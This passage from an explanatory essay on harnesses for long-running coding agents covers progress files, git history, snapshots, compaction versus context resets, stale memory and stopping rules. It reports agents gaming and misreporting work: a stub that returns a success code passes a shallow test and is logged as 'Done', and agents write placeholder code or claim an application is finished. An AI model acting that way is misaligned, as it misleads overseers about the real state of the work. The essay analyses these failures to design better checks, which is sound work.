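A progress file records what an agent believed about its work at the end of a session, and the agent may have been wrong. A git commit includes a message from the same agent, but it also records the exact lines that changed. An agent in a later session can check the notes against those lines and restore the code from any commit.

### Checking a note against the diff

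Here is an invented example from the chat application. The progress file contains this entry:

```
Session 131. Feature 104: export a conversation as a PDF
Done. Export button works and shows a success message. Tests pass.
```

The task list agrees and has `passes` set to true. Nine sessions later, an agent is adding a way to email the exported PDF and finds no file to attach. It runs `git log -- export.js export.test.js`, which lists the commits that changed the export code or its test. There is only one, with the message "Add PDF export". The agent opens its diff:

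```
+async function exportConversation(id) {
+  // TODO: create the PDF
+  return { ok: true, file: "conversation.pdf" };
+}

+expect((await exportConversation(7)).ok).toBe(true);
```

The function is a stub that returns a success code and a file name but never creates a file. The test passes because it checks only the success code. The note's descriptions of the button, the success message and the test were correct, but "Done" was wrong.

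The agent could have found the stub by opening `export.js`, but the git history also shows that no working version ever existed. The agent therefore can't restore the feature from an earlier commit. It has to set `passes` back to false, correct the progress file, and then build the feature.

The commit message was no better than the note, and the opening routines described earlier have agents read only the messages, so an agent will usually open a diff only when something already looks wrong. Missing code is also easier to spot in a diff than faulty code. If the export worked but dropped accented letters, the diff could look fine, and the agent would have to run the program to find the problem.

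### Going back to a working version

Anthropic wants descriptive commits partly so that agents can revert bad changes and recover working states. Suppose sending a message worked 100 commits ago and fails now. `git bisect` picks a commit in the middle, the agent tests it, and git discards the half of the range that can't contain the fault. Repeating this finds the commit that broke the feature in about seven tests. This is a good reason to end every session in a clean state, because an agent can't test a version that doesn't start.

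The agent can revert a single bad commit. Little else is lost if that commit contains only one feature, but if a session put three features and a reorganisation of the code into it, reverting removes all of them. When the commit also includes the `passes` mark and the progress entry, reverting correctly removes the mark but also deletes the entry about the approach that failed. The agent should therefore write a new entry explaining the revert.

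Git restores only the files it tracks. *Returning to Development States* (2026) lists other things an agent changes as it works, such as installed packages, databases and running services. If an agent reverts code that added a column to a database, the column may still be there. The paper proposes saving the state of the whole machine so that a new agent can continue from a promising earlier point.

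### Snapshots between commits

An agent can also ruin an hour of work before committing any of it. Some coding tools therefore save a snapshot of the files at each step in a shadow repository, a second git repository that leaves the project's own history untouched. OpenDev, the tool described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), saves one whenever a step changes files. Its undo command compares the current files with the snapshot and restores those that differ.

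Cline, another coding tool, takes shadow snapshots by default, and these include files that the project's repository doesn't track. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), users can restore the files, the task history or both. Restoring only the files seems most useful after a failed attempt, because the agent gets the old code back and keeps the record of what went wrong.

*AgentRewind* (2026) lets the agent itself decide when to return to an earlier point. It commits the workspace to a separate repository at every step, and the agent can list the earlier points. Restoring one deletes files created after it, undoes later changes and brings back deleted files, but only for the paths that AgentRewind tracks.

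Claude Code saves a checkpoint for each prompt that starts a turn. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that these checkpoints are not a backup. They miss files changed only by shell commands and most edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. Restoring a checkpoint also can't unsend a message. An unattended session may run from a single prompt, which would leave only one checkpoint for all of its work.

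Snapshots can also show the edits that led to a commit. *Tracybot* (2026) saves a snapshot after each agent edit and links the chain of snapshots to the developer's eventual commit with a git note, which annotates the commit without changing it. The chain stays on the developer's machine.

### Recording the reasons

A diff doesn't show why the agent chose one change over another. In *Lore*, Stetsenko (2026) calls this missing reasoning the "Decision Shadow" and proposes putting it in the commit message. Lore uses git trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of the message, and git can already search them.

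Stetsenko's sample commit makes an application renew a user's login after any error code in the 400s. That looks careless, and a later agent might well "fix" it by handling only the code for an expired login. The trailers explain why it shouldn't:

| Trailer | Content in the sample |
|---|---|
| `Constraint` | The login service offers no way to inspect a login token |
| `Rejected` | Making tokens last 24 hours, which breaks the security policy; renewing them on a timer, which causes a race condition (a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first) |
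| `Directive` | Don't handle fewer error codes without first checking how the login service behaves |
| `Not-tested` | A login service that takes more than 500 milliseconds to start |

The body of the commit message also records that the service returns inconsistent codes when a login expires. These reasons stay attached to the change even after someone trims the progress file. Under the proposal, an agent could run one command to see every recorded decision about a file before editing it.

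The permanence is also a drawback, because the warning will still be there after someone repairs the login service. Stetsenko's design includes a command that flags constraints that may be out of date. The command can't verify that the agent gave the true reason for a constraint, and Stetsenko concedes that Lore doesn't solve the problem of trust. Lore is also untested. Stetsenko suggests comparing two teams on the same project for six months, but with only one team per method, it would be hard to separate Lore's effect from differences between the teams.

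*PROJECTMEM* (2026) keeps similar information in a plain-text log next to the code. Each entry is an issue, an attempt, a fix, a decision or a note, and a new decision can explicitly retire an old one. Before editing a file, an agent can run the tool's check, which lists the failed attempts recorded for that file.

Both designs depend on someone writing down the reason in a set format. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (Guo, 2026) presents Rekal, a tool that saves the conversation instead. After each commit, Rekal extracts the messages and tool calls from the agent's session, removes secrets and stores the result with a link to the commit.

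Guo tested whether these records help answer developers' questions, using 15 questions about a documentation project and 15 about a software system of roughly 50,000 lines. An AI judge scored the retrieved material 1 if it was sufficient to answer the question, 0.5 if it was partly sufficient and 0 if it wasn't:

| Material retrieved | Documentation project | Software system |
|---|---|---|
| Best-matching past sessions | 0.20 | 0.07 |
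| Map of the project's structure | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Map, plus past sessions when the match is strong | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Account of a decision, assembled from many sessions | 0.47 | 0.83 |

Guo acknowledges that most of the uncertainty ranges overlap, and he built the tool he was testing. On "why" questions about the software system, the assembled accounts scored 0.50, while the structural map scored 1.00. This fits badly with his explanation, because he designed the accounts for "why" questions, but there were too few such questions about the system to conclude much.

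Poorly matched sessions lowered the score. On a separate set of 12 questions, it fell from 0.63 with the map alone to 0.29 when past sessions were added regardless of how well they matched. Guo also found that, apart from questions sent to the wrong kind of search, every failure came from a reason that nobody had stated during the session, so better searching can't recover it.

### Git-style commands for an agent's notes

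*Git Context Controller* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies git's operations to the agent's notes as well as its code. A folder called `.GCC` holds a project roadmap. For each branch, it also holds milestone summaries, a detailed log of the agent's observations, thoughts and actions, and a description of the project's files and settings.

The agent has four commands and decides when to use each. COMMIT writes a milestone summary and saves it with the code in an ordinary git commit. BRANCH starts a separate set of notes for trying another approach, and MERGE combines the results with the main line. CONTEXT retrieves notes, from the roadmap down to individual steps in the log. An agent that takes over a task must call CONTEXT first.

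Wu and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports that an agent must fix. With Claude 4 Sonnet, they added its parts in stages:

| Parts in use | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 67.2% |
| Roadmap and COMMIT | 69.1% |
| Also the detailed log and CONTEXT | 75.3% |
| Also the description of files and settings | 77.8% |
| Also BRANCH and MERGE | 80.2% |

The second row most closely resembles a progress file with regular commits, and its gain of 1.9 points, about ten bugs, could easily be due to chance. The largest gain came when the agent could look up details that the summaries left out.

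Part of the improvement may come from doing more work. The full system made about 111 tool calls per bug. SWE-Agent, the standard agent it extends, made 62 and fixed 66.6% of the bugs, while a rival design that periodically condenses its earlier work made 84 and fixed 74.0%. Wu and colleagues give the context window as both 32,768 and 327,000 tokens, so it's unclear how often the agents had to rely on their notes.

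None of these tasks resembles a multi-day run. People had fixed 455 of the 500 bugs within an hour each. Wu and colleagues claim that an agent using a different model can resume from the saved state, but the benchmark doesn't test this. Stetsenko sees the system as a way to organise notes within one session.

### Learning from old commits

*CommitDistill* (Chukkapalli, Avula and colleagues, 2026) extracts short statements from existing commit messages. It uses nine fixed text patterns to find wording such as "must", "fixed by" or "happens when", and sorts the matches into facts, solutions and recurring problems. For example, someone who breaks the links in a project's documentation could then find a one-sentence rule from a commit made two years earlier.

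The patterns found 1,167 statements in 25,000 commits from five projects. Two researchers labelled 40 of these and, after settling their disagreements, judged 21 useful. Most of the others were fragments that made no sense alone. *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (2026) uses a language model for the extraction instead. This should catch rules that lack the trigger words, though a model can misread a commit.

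When results were limited to 256 characters per question, CommitDistill returned the answer to 9 of 12 questions, compared with 4 for BM25, a standard keyword search, and 1 for git's own message search. But Chukkapalli and colleagues chose questions whose answers CommitDistill had already extracted, so the test doesn't measure what its patterns miss.

They also gave a model the subject lines of 200 bug fixes and asked which files and functions needed changing. Its average score, out of 2, was 0.703 without any history, 0.718 with CommitDistill and 0.733 with short commit-message excerpts that BM25 retrieved. These differences could be due to chance. History seemed to help on the 102 fixes where the model had scored worst without it, but some of those scores would have risen on a second attempt anyway.

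Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a clearer benefit on a similar task in *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory*. They let an agent running on GPT-4o search the 7,000 commits before each bug report, along with any linked discussions and summaries of the 200 most frequently edited files. The agent then guessed which files needed changing. Its first five guesses included all the correct files for 76.5% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs, up from 71.6% without the history.

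For projects with fewer than 10,000 commits, accuracy fell from 67.4% to 54.3%. That is a difference of only six bugs out of 46, but Wang and colleagues think irrelevant search results distracted the agent. An application that an agent has just built may have only a few hundred commits. Those commits are all recent and about the same piece of work, so the result may not apply to them, but it's a reason not to expect much from this kind of search early in a run.

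Old commits can help an agent by showing which files developers changed together. Sehgal and colleagues examined such pairs of files in 852 bug-fix commits and found that 47% of the pairs had no connection through imports or test names. An agent that reads only the code could easily change one file and miss the other. The researchers' design, Stratum, therefore combines the code's structure with links from git history and notes from agents.

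Only the notes have been tested so far, using a prototype with four of the nine planned tools. Claude Sonnet investigated eight real bugs and recorded what it found. The smaller Claude Haiku then started with an empty conversation and looked for the same bugs. It named the right file in 21 of 24 attempts with the notes and in 6 of 24 with only code search. With the notes, it also read less than a quarter as much text.

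This comes closer to a controlled test of a progress log than anything in the developers' accounts. But Sonnet had solved all eight bugs, so its notes contained the answers. The experiment shows that an agent can save a lot of work by reading a correct note about the problem it is working on. It doesn't test notes about related problems or the links from git history.

### Can git replace the progress file?

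Despite the title of his paper, even Guo adds a record of conversations to git. Commits alone have several weaknesses as memory.

The first weakness is vague commit messages. CommitDistill found 186 statements per thousand commits in the database Redis, whose developers write unusually detailed messages, and only 6 in the testing tool JUnit 5. Coding agents usually summarise the diff in their messages, according to Stetsenko, and a later agent could get that information from the diff itself. This is probably the easiest weakness to fix, because developers can add a request for reasons to the harness's prompt.

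Huge commits make the history less useful even when their messages are good, because an agent has to work out which of 40 changed files belong to which decision. Limiting each session to one feature helps, as long as the agent commits at least once per session.

Work that the agent never commits is a bigger problem, because a failed attempt that it deletes leaves no trace in the history either. *GitHarness* (2026) has the same gap by design. It saves each successful turn with the user's full requirements so that an agent can return to it, but it doesn't save failed turns. An agent could commit failed attempts to a separate branch, but a line in the progress file takes less work and is easier to find.

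Finally, the history outgrows the context window. If a run makes 250 commits, each with a 50-token message and a 2,000-token diff, the messages total 12,500 tokens and the diffs total 500,000. If the messages were as detailed as Stetsenko's sample, at roughly 200 tokens each, they would total 50,000. Willison likes to start a session by asking the agent about recent changes, but the last 20 commits cover about 1% of the work in a run of 2,000 sessions.

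The agent can search the rest, and simple tools may be enough. Wang and colleagues got better results on Django bugs with keyword search than with embeddings, which match text by meaning. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues studied eleven coding tools and found that none uses embeddings to search code.

But an agent has to know there is something to search for. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that agents may not make good use of the history they have, and suggests training them to find relevant commits and check old explanations against the code and tests. In the PDF example, the diff was available for nine sessions before an agent had a reason to open it.

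## Summarising the conversation or starting afresh

When a conversation nears the context window's limit, the harness can either compact it into a summary and let the agent continue, or reset the context and start a new session from a written handover.

Summarising the conversation and starting afresh are more alike than they sound, because either way the model relies on a written account of work that is no longer in its context. But after a reset, the next agent also has to read the notes and test the application, and it can continue only if the handover contains enough information. Anthropic lists the drawbacks of resets as a more complicated harness, extra tokens and delay.

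Compaction is easier to set up, but its losses accumulate because each new summary condenses the previous one. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of summarising the full history each time instead. With Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13, and writing the summary would take about 26 minutes.

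In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. Only 9.7% of the sessions compacted at least once, and those did so 3.7 times on average. The share was 18.4% for Codex and 4.5% for Claude Code, a difference Zhu and colleagues attribute to Codex's shorter context. About 86% of compactions happened while the agent was working through a request, with no new message from the user.

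Zhu and colleagues inferred the compactions from sudden drops of at least 64,000 tokens, so they will have missed smaller ones. At least half of the sessions consisted of a single request, whereas the harness for a multi-day run routinely has to deal with full context windows.

### One bug hunt, two ways

Suppose users of the invented chat application sometimes see a message they sent appear twice. After two hours on the bug, the agent knows or believes four things:

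- The bug appears only if the connection drops just after the user presses Send.
- The second copy always arrives exactly 30 seconds after the first.
- Clicking Send twice isn't the cause.
- The database probably is, although an hour of looking there has turned up nothing.

The browser resends any message that the server hasn't confirmed within 30 seconds. If the connection drops at the wrong moment, the server has the message but the browser never receives the confirmation.

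Now the window fills up. Compaction might produce this summary:

```
Fixing duplicate messages. They appear if the connection drops just
after Send. The second copy arrives later. Not double clicks. Likely a
database problem: checking how messages.js saves them.
```

The agent resumes work within moments and can still reproduce the bug. But the summary has "later" instead of "30 seconds", so when the agent finds a 30-second timer in the code, it has no reason to connect it to the bug. It also keeps searching the database, because the summary lists that as the current task.

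With a reset, the agent might leave this handover:

```
Bug: some messages appear twice after the connection drops.
The second copy arrives exactly 30 seconds after the first.
Ruled out: double clicks. Guess, not tested: the database.
```

The new agent spends several minutes reading the notes and starting the application. It isn't partway through a database search, so it may well look for a 30-second timer first and find the cause quickly. But the notes omit when the connection has to drop. If the agent disconnects, reconnects and then sends a message, only one copy appears, and the agent could conclude that somebody has already fixed the bug.

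The omissions could easily have been the other way round, since the model chooses what to leave out in both cases. The difference in direction is more typical, because compaction tends to keep an agent on its current path even when the path is wrong, while a reset lets a new agent choose another but means repeating some work.

### Context anxiety

Anthropic first relied on resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". Compaction didn't solve the problem, because the habit could persist in the shortened conversation. Starting a fresh agent with a structured handover solved it, so resets became essential to the harness.

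In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had "largely removed" the habit, and the company dropped resets from its next harness. Each agent in that harness worked in one continuous session for the whole build, with automatic compaction. In a later post about its Managed Agents service, Anthropic described the habit as "gone" and the resets as "dead weight".

A habit that is largely gone could still spoil an occasional long run, and neither post gives its frequency with either model. Both posts rely on the developers' experience of running the harness, which is reasonable evidence about a strong habit but can't show that a rare one has disappeared.

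The March harness dropped the resets but still began with a written specification, and its agents still communicated through files. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, compaction alone had not stopped Opus 4.5 from attempting the whole claude.ai clone at once, so the model still needed a plan even if it no longer hurried.

The resets show how a harness's assumptions about its model go out of date. Anthropic concluded that developers should test those assumptions, which may also have been wrong from the start. The developer first cut many parts of the harness at once, but performance fell and he could not easily tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time, which later led him to drop the division into sprints with Opus 4.6.

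Conversely, a developer who moves a run to an older or cheaper model may need to restore the context resets.

### Idling on the island

Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model than Opus 4.5, has since had trouble with compaction alone, though in a very different setting. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island. They asked it to be curious but gave it no task, and automatic replies kept it going whenever it stopped. Thirteen copies each ran for 30 hours, building towers, climbing and inventing sports.

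With compaction alone, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. Cloos and colleagues therefore reset the session every hour and told the agent five minutes beforehand to update its memory files. Each new session received the agent's full knowledge file and a one-line summary of every event it had recorded. The researchers found that this helped, but some agents still had idle spells in which they answered each prompt to continue with a single dot.

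This is weak evidence because it is a side remark in an appendix, without counts or a controlled comparison. It still casts some doubt on the idea that newer models no longer need resets. The model, the task and the harness all differed from Anthropic's, and any of these differences could explain the result.

The model seems the least likely explanation. Opus 4.7 came after Opus 4.5, and idling is a different fault from context anxiety, which makes an agent rush to finish its remaining work. The island agents had no work to finish.

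The task is therefore the most plausible cause. An agent with 120 unfinished features always has something to do next, but one that has already climbed the hills and stacked the blocks has to invent something to do. If this is right, coding agents should be most likely to idle when their task list is nearly complete or everything left on it is blocked.

The harness may have contributed. In Anthropic's builds, a second agent sent work back with specific faults to fix, while the island agents received the same request to continue every time. Once an agent has idled for a while, its summary may mostly describe idling, and the model may then keep idling. The island runs also lasted much longer than the multi-hour builds Anthropic described, which left more time for this pattern to develop. Running one model on a long task list for 30 hours, once with hourly resets and once without, could test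 these explanations, but neither group did this.

Cloos and colleagues tested whether the notes carried anything useful across the resets by giving the same one-hour tasks to the 13 experienced agents and 13 agents with empty memory files. Both groups used the same model, so only the files could make a consistent difference. When asked to put objects on the island's highest point, the experienced agents placed 10.3 on average and the others 3.5. The experienced agents did no better at building a single tall tower, perhaps because an hour was long enough to learn that from scratch.

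The researchers also deleted every mention of one technique, a way of making extra blocks, from a single agent's files. The average number of towers it built in an hour fell from six to two, while its scores on the other three tasks didn't change. The affected task involved stacking virtual blocks rather than programming, but this is better evidence than any of the developers' accounts that notes can carry skills across a reset.

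### How short a conversation can be

If a good handover preserves what matters, a harness should be able to start afresh far more often than the context window requires. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. When the conversation reached a set length, the harness prompted the model to stop and write a recap, then opened a new conversation containing only the standing instructions, the original task and the recap. The paper calls this compaction, but it is much like a reset with the recap placed directly in the prompt instead of in a file.

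In the most extreme version, the model took a single action, such as running one command, updated its recap and started again. These were the results on the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified:

| When the conversation restarted | Opus 4.5 | GPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| At 36,000 tokens | 73.6% | 88.8% |
| At 24,000 tokens | 72.0% | 85.0% |
| At 18,000 tokens | 74.8% | 85.0% |
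| At 12,000 tokens | 68.8% | 84.6% |
| After every action | 70.2% | 82.4% |

The models lost surprisingly little when restarted. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, restarting after every action raised Opus's score from 47.2% to 51.8% and lowered GPT's from 87.6% to 84.3%. Across six collections of tasks, including fact-finding and customer service, restarting at a fixed length changed scores by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points.

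The gains in the table are harder to interpret than the absence of large losses. At the 36,000-token setting, at least half of the bug fixes never triggered a restart, so chance may account for some of the improvement. The tasks were also short, with a median conversation without restarts of 32,000 tokens for Opus and 18,000 for GPT. The experiment shows that a strong model can hand over a bug fix many times without much harm, but not that the same method would work for building a 200-feature application.

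Weaker models coped less well with restarts. Belcak and colleagues tested five smaller open-weight models, and all five fixed fewer bugs when they restarted at 12,000 tokens. MiniMax M2.7's fix rate fell from 72.6% to 67.8%, while Qwen 3 Coder Next's fell from 53.0% to 3.6%. Qwen wrote so much that each conversation had little room for useful work before the next recap. Someone planning frequent resets should therefore test them on the model that will do the work.

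Belcak and colleagues estimate that restarts make long tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, but this assumes providers would charge less for models limited to short contexts. At current prices, restarting at 12,000 tokens cut the cost of the SWE-bench test from $420 to $313 for Opus but raised it from $168 to $203 for GPT, which wrote considerably more text.

The most useful thing in the paper for someone building a harness may be its recap prompt for coding tasks, which asks for six things:

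1. The objective, in one line.
2. Established facts, with exact file paths, values and error messages, kept separate from unverified ideas.
3. Each file changed, what changed in it, and whether the agent has checked the change.
4. The exact checks the agent ran and how they turned out.
5. Failed approaches that nobody should repeat.
6. The remaining plan in order, including the very next command or edit and the condition for being finished.

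In the bug hunt, the second item would probably have saved the 30-second interval, and the fourth would have saved the way to reproduce the bug.

Belcak and colleagues adopted this form after finding that ordinary summaries worked less well. A summary tends to give every fact equal weight and to overemphasise whatever came up repeatedly. The best recaps were briefs for the remaining work and included the original task almost word for word. The paper gives no figures for that comparison, but the advice makes sense, because an agent that has spent an hour working on the database will have a conversation full of database code, most of which the next agent doesn't need.

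### What a summary can't keep

Even a careful recap is limited because the agent writes it before knowing what it will need later. Tirmazi and colleagues analyse this mathematically as a problem of communication between two people. One has read the entire history and may send a single message to the other, who must then answer a question about the history from that message alone. The sender doesn't know what the question will be. Researchers in communication complexity have worked out how long the message must be for many kinds of question.

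The paper's main theorem is that compaction is the same problem. For a given set of possible questions and an acceptable error rate, the shortest adequate summary is exactly as long as the shortest adequate message. If the questions need a long message, no prompt or model can make a short summary work. The paper also proves that keeping selected pieces of the original conversation can take more room than writing a new summary. For one family of questions, the gap grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

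They then tried a case where the theory gives a clear standard. They put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether particular items were on the list. Answers based on the summary were wrong almost as often as random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for such checks, made far fewer errors in the same space. A coding agent that has to remember which of 15,000 files it has checked should keep the list in a file.

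The theorem covers a single compaction and assumes that the agent has only the summary. In practice, an agent can reopen a file, rerun a test or search the git history. Belcak and colleagues make a similar point with an agent that watches a long series of coin tosses and must later report the result of one particular toss. Compaction will eventually make it fail unless the harness has stored every message where the agent can look it up.

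Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, stores messages this way. Its "session" is a log of everything that has happened, and the harness can add events to it but never deletes any. The log is kept outside the context window, the harness and the machine on which the agent runs its code. The harness can still summarise or trim what the model sees, but the original events remain available. The agent can use the `getEvents()` function to continue from where it last stopped reading, or to go back to the events just before a particular moment.

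The separation also helps after a crash. In Anthropic's first design, the log, the harness and the agent's files shared one container (an isolated environment for running software), so the session was lost if the container failed. Now a new harness can load the log and resume from the last event. Anthropic also says it can't predict how future models will need their context managed, so it guarantees only that the log will survive and leaves trimming the context to harnesses that developers can replace.

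Anthropic reports that sessions start faster under the new design but doesn't say whether agents recover lost details or finish more work. Retrieving events by position helps an agent only if it has some idea of what it is missing and when it happened. After the compaction in the bug hunt, the agent could look up the 30-second interval in the log, but only if it suspected that the timing mattered.

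### Evidence that has gone out of date

An agent that does look something up can still be misled, because a record that was accurate when written may describe code that has since changed. Suppose session 108 records a failed test, session 109 fixes the fault, and a later agent retrieves only the record from session 108. That agent may spend its session repairing code that already works. An old record of a passing test can be worse, because an agent that trusts it won't rerun the test even though the code has changed.

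In *MemTrace*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a memory system to prevent this. Whenever the agent completes a piece of work, such as an edit or a test run, the system stores a permanent record of it and the files, functions and tests involved. One graph links the records, so a repair points back to the failure it fixed, and a second graph maps the current code. After the context is cleared, the system retrieves records relevant to the next step and checks each one against the current code. It automatically restores a record only if the conditions behind it still hold and no later record has replaced it. Otherwise the agent reads the file or runs the test again.

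The researchers compared the full system with reduced versions on two collections of longer programming tasks, using a DeepSeek model in Codex:

| Version | SWE-EVO (46 tasks) | DeepSWE (113 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's own context management | 47.8% | 35.4% |
| Stored records with simple search | 65.2% | 32.1% |
| Full system without links between records | 65.2% | 34.5% |
| Full system without the map of the code | 69.6% | 44.2% |
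| Full system | 69.6% | 56.6% |

On DeepSWE, storing the old records and searching them didn't help. Linking the records to each other raised the score to 44.2%, and adding the map of the code raised it to 56.6%. Without the links, the map made little difference. On SWE-EVO, simple storage produced most of the gain, and the full system solved only two more tasks than the best rival method. No version removed only the check against the current code, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from catching stale evidence. In Codex, the system lengthened tasks from 42 to 54 minutes on DeepSWE and from 30 to 82 minutes on SWE-EVO.

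Xu and colleagues also found that, of 9,226 stored records tied to particular files, 57.0% later had at least one of those files changed. A changed file doesn't necessarily make a record wrong, since the edit may be unrelated. But these tasks typically took an hour or two, and files have much more time to change in a run lasting days.

Some records are wrong from the beginning. One of the island agents wrongly noted that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and had to throw them instead. It became one of the weakest tower builders. When Cloos and colleagues deleted the claim from its files, its towers got significantly taller. The agents had instructions to mark unverified claims and rewrite disproven ones immediately, but an agent that believes placing doesn't work has little reason to try it again.

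A progress file can use a simple version of MemTrace's check. If each claim includes the commit at which the agent tested it and the files involved, a later session can run `git diff` on those files before relying on the claim, and repeat the test if they have changed. This won't catch a fault caused by another file or a new version of a library, and it wouldn't have helped the island agent, whose world had not changed. To catch these errors, the agent has to repeat the original test from time to time, even when nothing seems to have changed.

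## What restarts the agent and what lets it stop

Notes help only if something starts another session to read them. The harness's outer loop does this. When the agent finishes, the loop either starts it again or ends the run. Restarting the agent takes one line of code, but deciding when to stop is harder because the program needs some way to check whether the software is finished.

### The Ralph loop

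The best-known outer loop has no stopping rule at all. Geoffrey Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, named it after the naive, eager boy in *The Simpsons*:

```
repeat forever:
    start the agent with an empty conversation
    send it the text of PROMPT.md
    wait until it exits
```

Like Anthropic, Huntley keeps the project's state in files. A folder of specifications describes the software, `fix_plan.md` lists the missing work in order of priority, and `AGENT.md` explains how to build and run the project. Each session follows roughly the same steps as in Anthropic's harness, but the agent must also search the code before building an item to check whether that item already exists.

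Anthropic's November harness protects its task list from editing, but Huntley treats his as disposable. When the list runs out or the agent goes off track, he deletes it and runs the loop with a different prompt that has the agent compare the code with the specifications and write a new list. This gives the agent a chance to add requirements the first list missed. But a count like "180 of 200 features pass" is a poor measure of progress if the total can change.

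The loop is only four lines long, but it needs supervision. Huntley watches the agent's output for bad habits and adjusts the prompt. Sometimes a search misses existing code and the agent writes it a second time. Claude also tends to write placeholder code that compiles but does little, and Huntley warns that it may ignore his capitalised instruction not to. Some mornings the project doesn't compile, and he has to choose between resetting it with git and writing new prompts to fix it. One of his specifications defined the same keyword in two conflicting ways, which he noticed only after a month. He expects the method to get a new project about 90% done, and he wouldn't use it on existing code.

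Huntley's own project suited an endless loop. In *i ran Claude in a loop for three months*, he describes building a programming language called Cursed. The goal was a "Gen-Z compiler", and Claude was free to implement anything, so there was always something left to add. In an ordinary product, these endless additions are a fault, which Huntley calls "overbaking". HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* gives the example of a loop that ran too long and added post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

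### Goals in Codex and Claude Code

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both built a loop with a stopping rule into their coding agents. OpenAI added the `/goal` command to Codex on 30 April. Willison (2026) called it OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*. Anthropic added a command with the same name to Claude Code in May, according to a guide by cfpperche.

In both products, the user's text serves as the starting prompt and the completion criteria, as OpenAI's *Prompting* explains for Codex. Both products keep the agent in the same conversation, whereas Ralph starts a new one each time, so a long goal depends on compaction. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI /goal*, described a bug in which Codex could lose its continuation instructions after compacting, and recommended splitting large goals into smaller ones.

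Claude Code stores a condition of up to 4,000 characters with the session. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn, the harness sends this condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, by default Claude Haiku. The small model classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible, and gives a reason. If the classification is "not yet met", Claude starts another turn with the reason as guidance. Otherwise, the goal ends.

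Codex stores the objective with the conversation, along with its status, budget and usage. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the working model itself marks the goal as complete, but its instructions require it to first check the objective against evidence such as changed files, test results or benchmark output. The model can't pause or clear a goal, or declare the budget spent. *Codex /goal Implementation*, by erbanku, describes the same permissions in Codex's code.

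Claude Code's judge is a different model from the one doing the work, but it can't run commands or open files, so it can judge only from what Claude has shown in the conversation. In Codex, the agent can inspect the whole project, but it is checking its own work. *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Codex's "achieved" status as the agent's own assessment, which is more accurate than OpenAI's statement that the evidence decides when a goal is complete.

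The products also limit runs differently. In Claude Code, a user can add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Claude reports its progress against the clause and the small model judges it, so the clause works more like an instruction than a hard limit. Running out of credit also ends the goal, but a temporary rate limit doesn't.

Codex can enforce a token budget. When the budget runs out, Codex should stop substantive work and summarise its progress, any blockers and the next step. Exhausting the budget doesn't count as completing the goal. *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a sample budget of 500,000 tokens with a reminder every 50,000. It also warns that a 12-hour run can use over 70% of a Pro subscriber's weekly quota. At that rate, the quota would run out after about 17 hours, too soon for a 30-hour run.

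Codex also won't automatically continue after a turn in which the agent used no tools, and Claude Code halts after several such turns in a row. Either rule would have stopped the island agents that answered every prompt with a single dot.

A run can also stall because of a background command, since Claude Code doesn't evaluate the goal while one is still running. A development server that never exits could therefore keep a finished goal open. By late September 2026, Anthropic had added check-ins that prompt Claude to look at background work and stop anything stuck. In an otherwise idle session, these come after 30 minutes, then an hour later, then two hours after that. Claude Code then waits for the user, whereas an earlier version would have kept checking. Limiting the check-ins saves money, but a stuck process could now hold up an unattended run for the rest of the night.

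### Stopping too early or never stopping

Most stopping rules can fail in both directions. The examples for the evaluator below come from claudekit's guide to `/goal`, and the others use the invented chat application:

| The run ends when | Usual error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent says it is done | Stops early | The agent writes a stub for the PDF export and reports that the application is finished |
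| Every task has a passing mark | Stops early if the list has gaps; never stops if an entry can't pass | Nobody listed deleting a conversation, so the run ends without it. Or the payment feature needs a password that the agent doesn't have |
| External tests pass | Stops early if the tests check too little; never stops if a test can't pass | The export test checks only for a success code. Or a test needs a server that no longer exists |
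| An evaluator agrees | Either, depending on the condition | It accepts a claim that the tests pass, though nobody ran them. Or it answers "not yet" forever because the goal is to improve "code quality" |
| The budget is spent | Either, because the rule ignores the state of the work | The tokens run out halfway through a feature. Or the agent finishes early and spends the rest on unwanted extras |

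A hard budget is the only one of these rules that is sure to end the run, so it makes sense to combine it with one of the others. It doesn't prevent early stopping, which requires a better check of the work. claudekit suggests replacing "all unit tests pass" with a condition that requires the test command's successful exit code to appear in the conversation. Claude Code users can go further with a Stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent finishes a turn and can keep it from stopping. A short script could run the tests itself and count the entries in `feature_list.json` that still have `passes` set to false.

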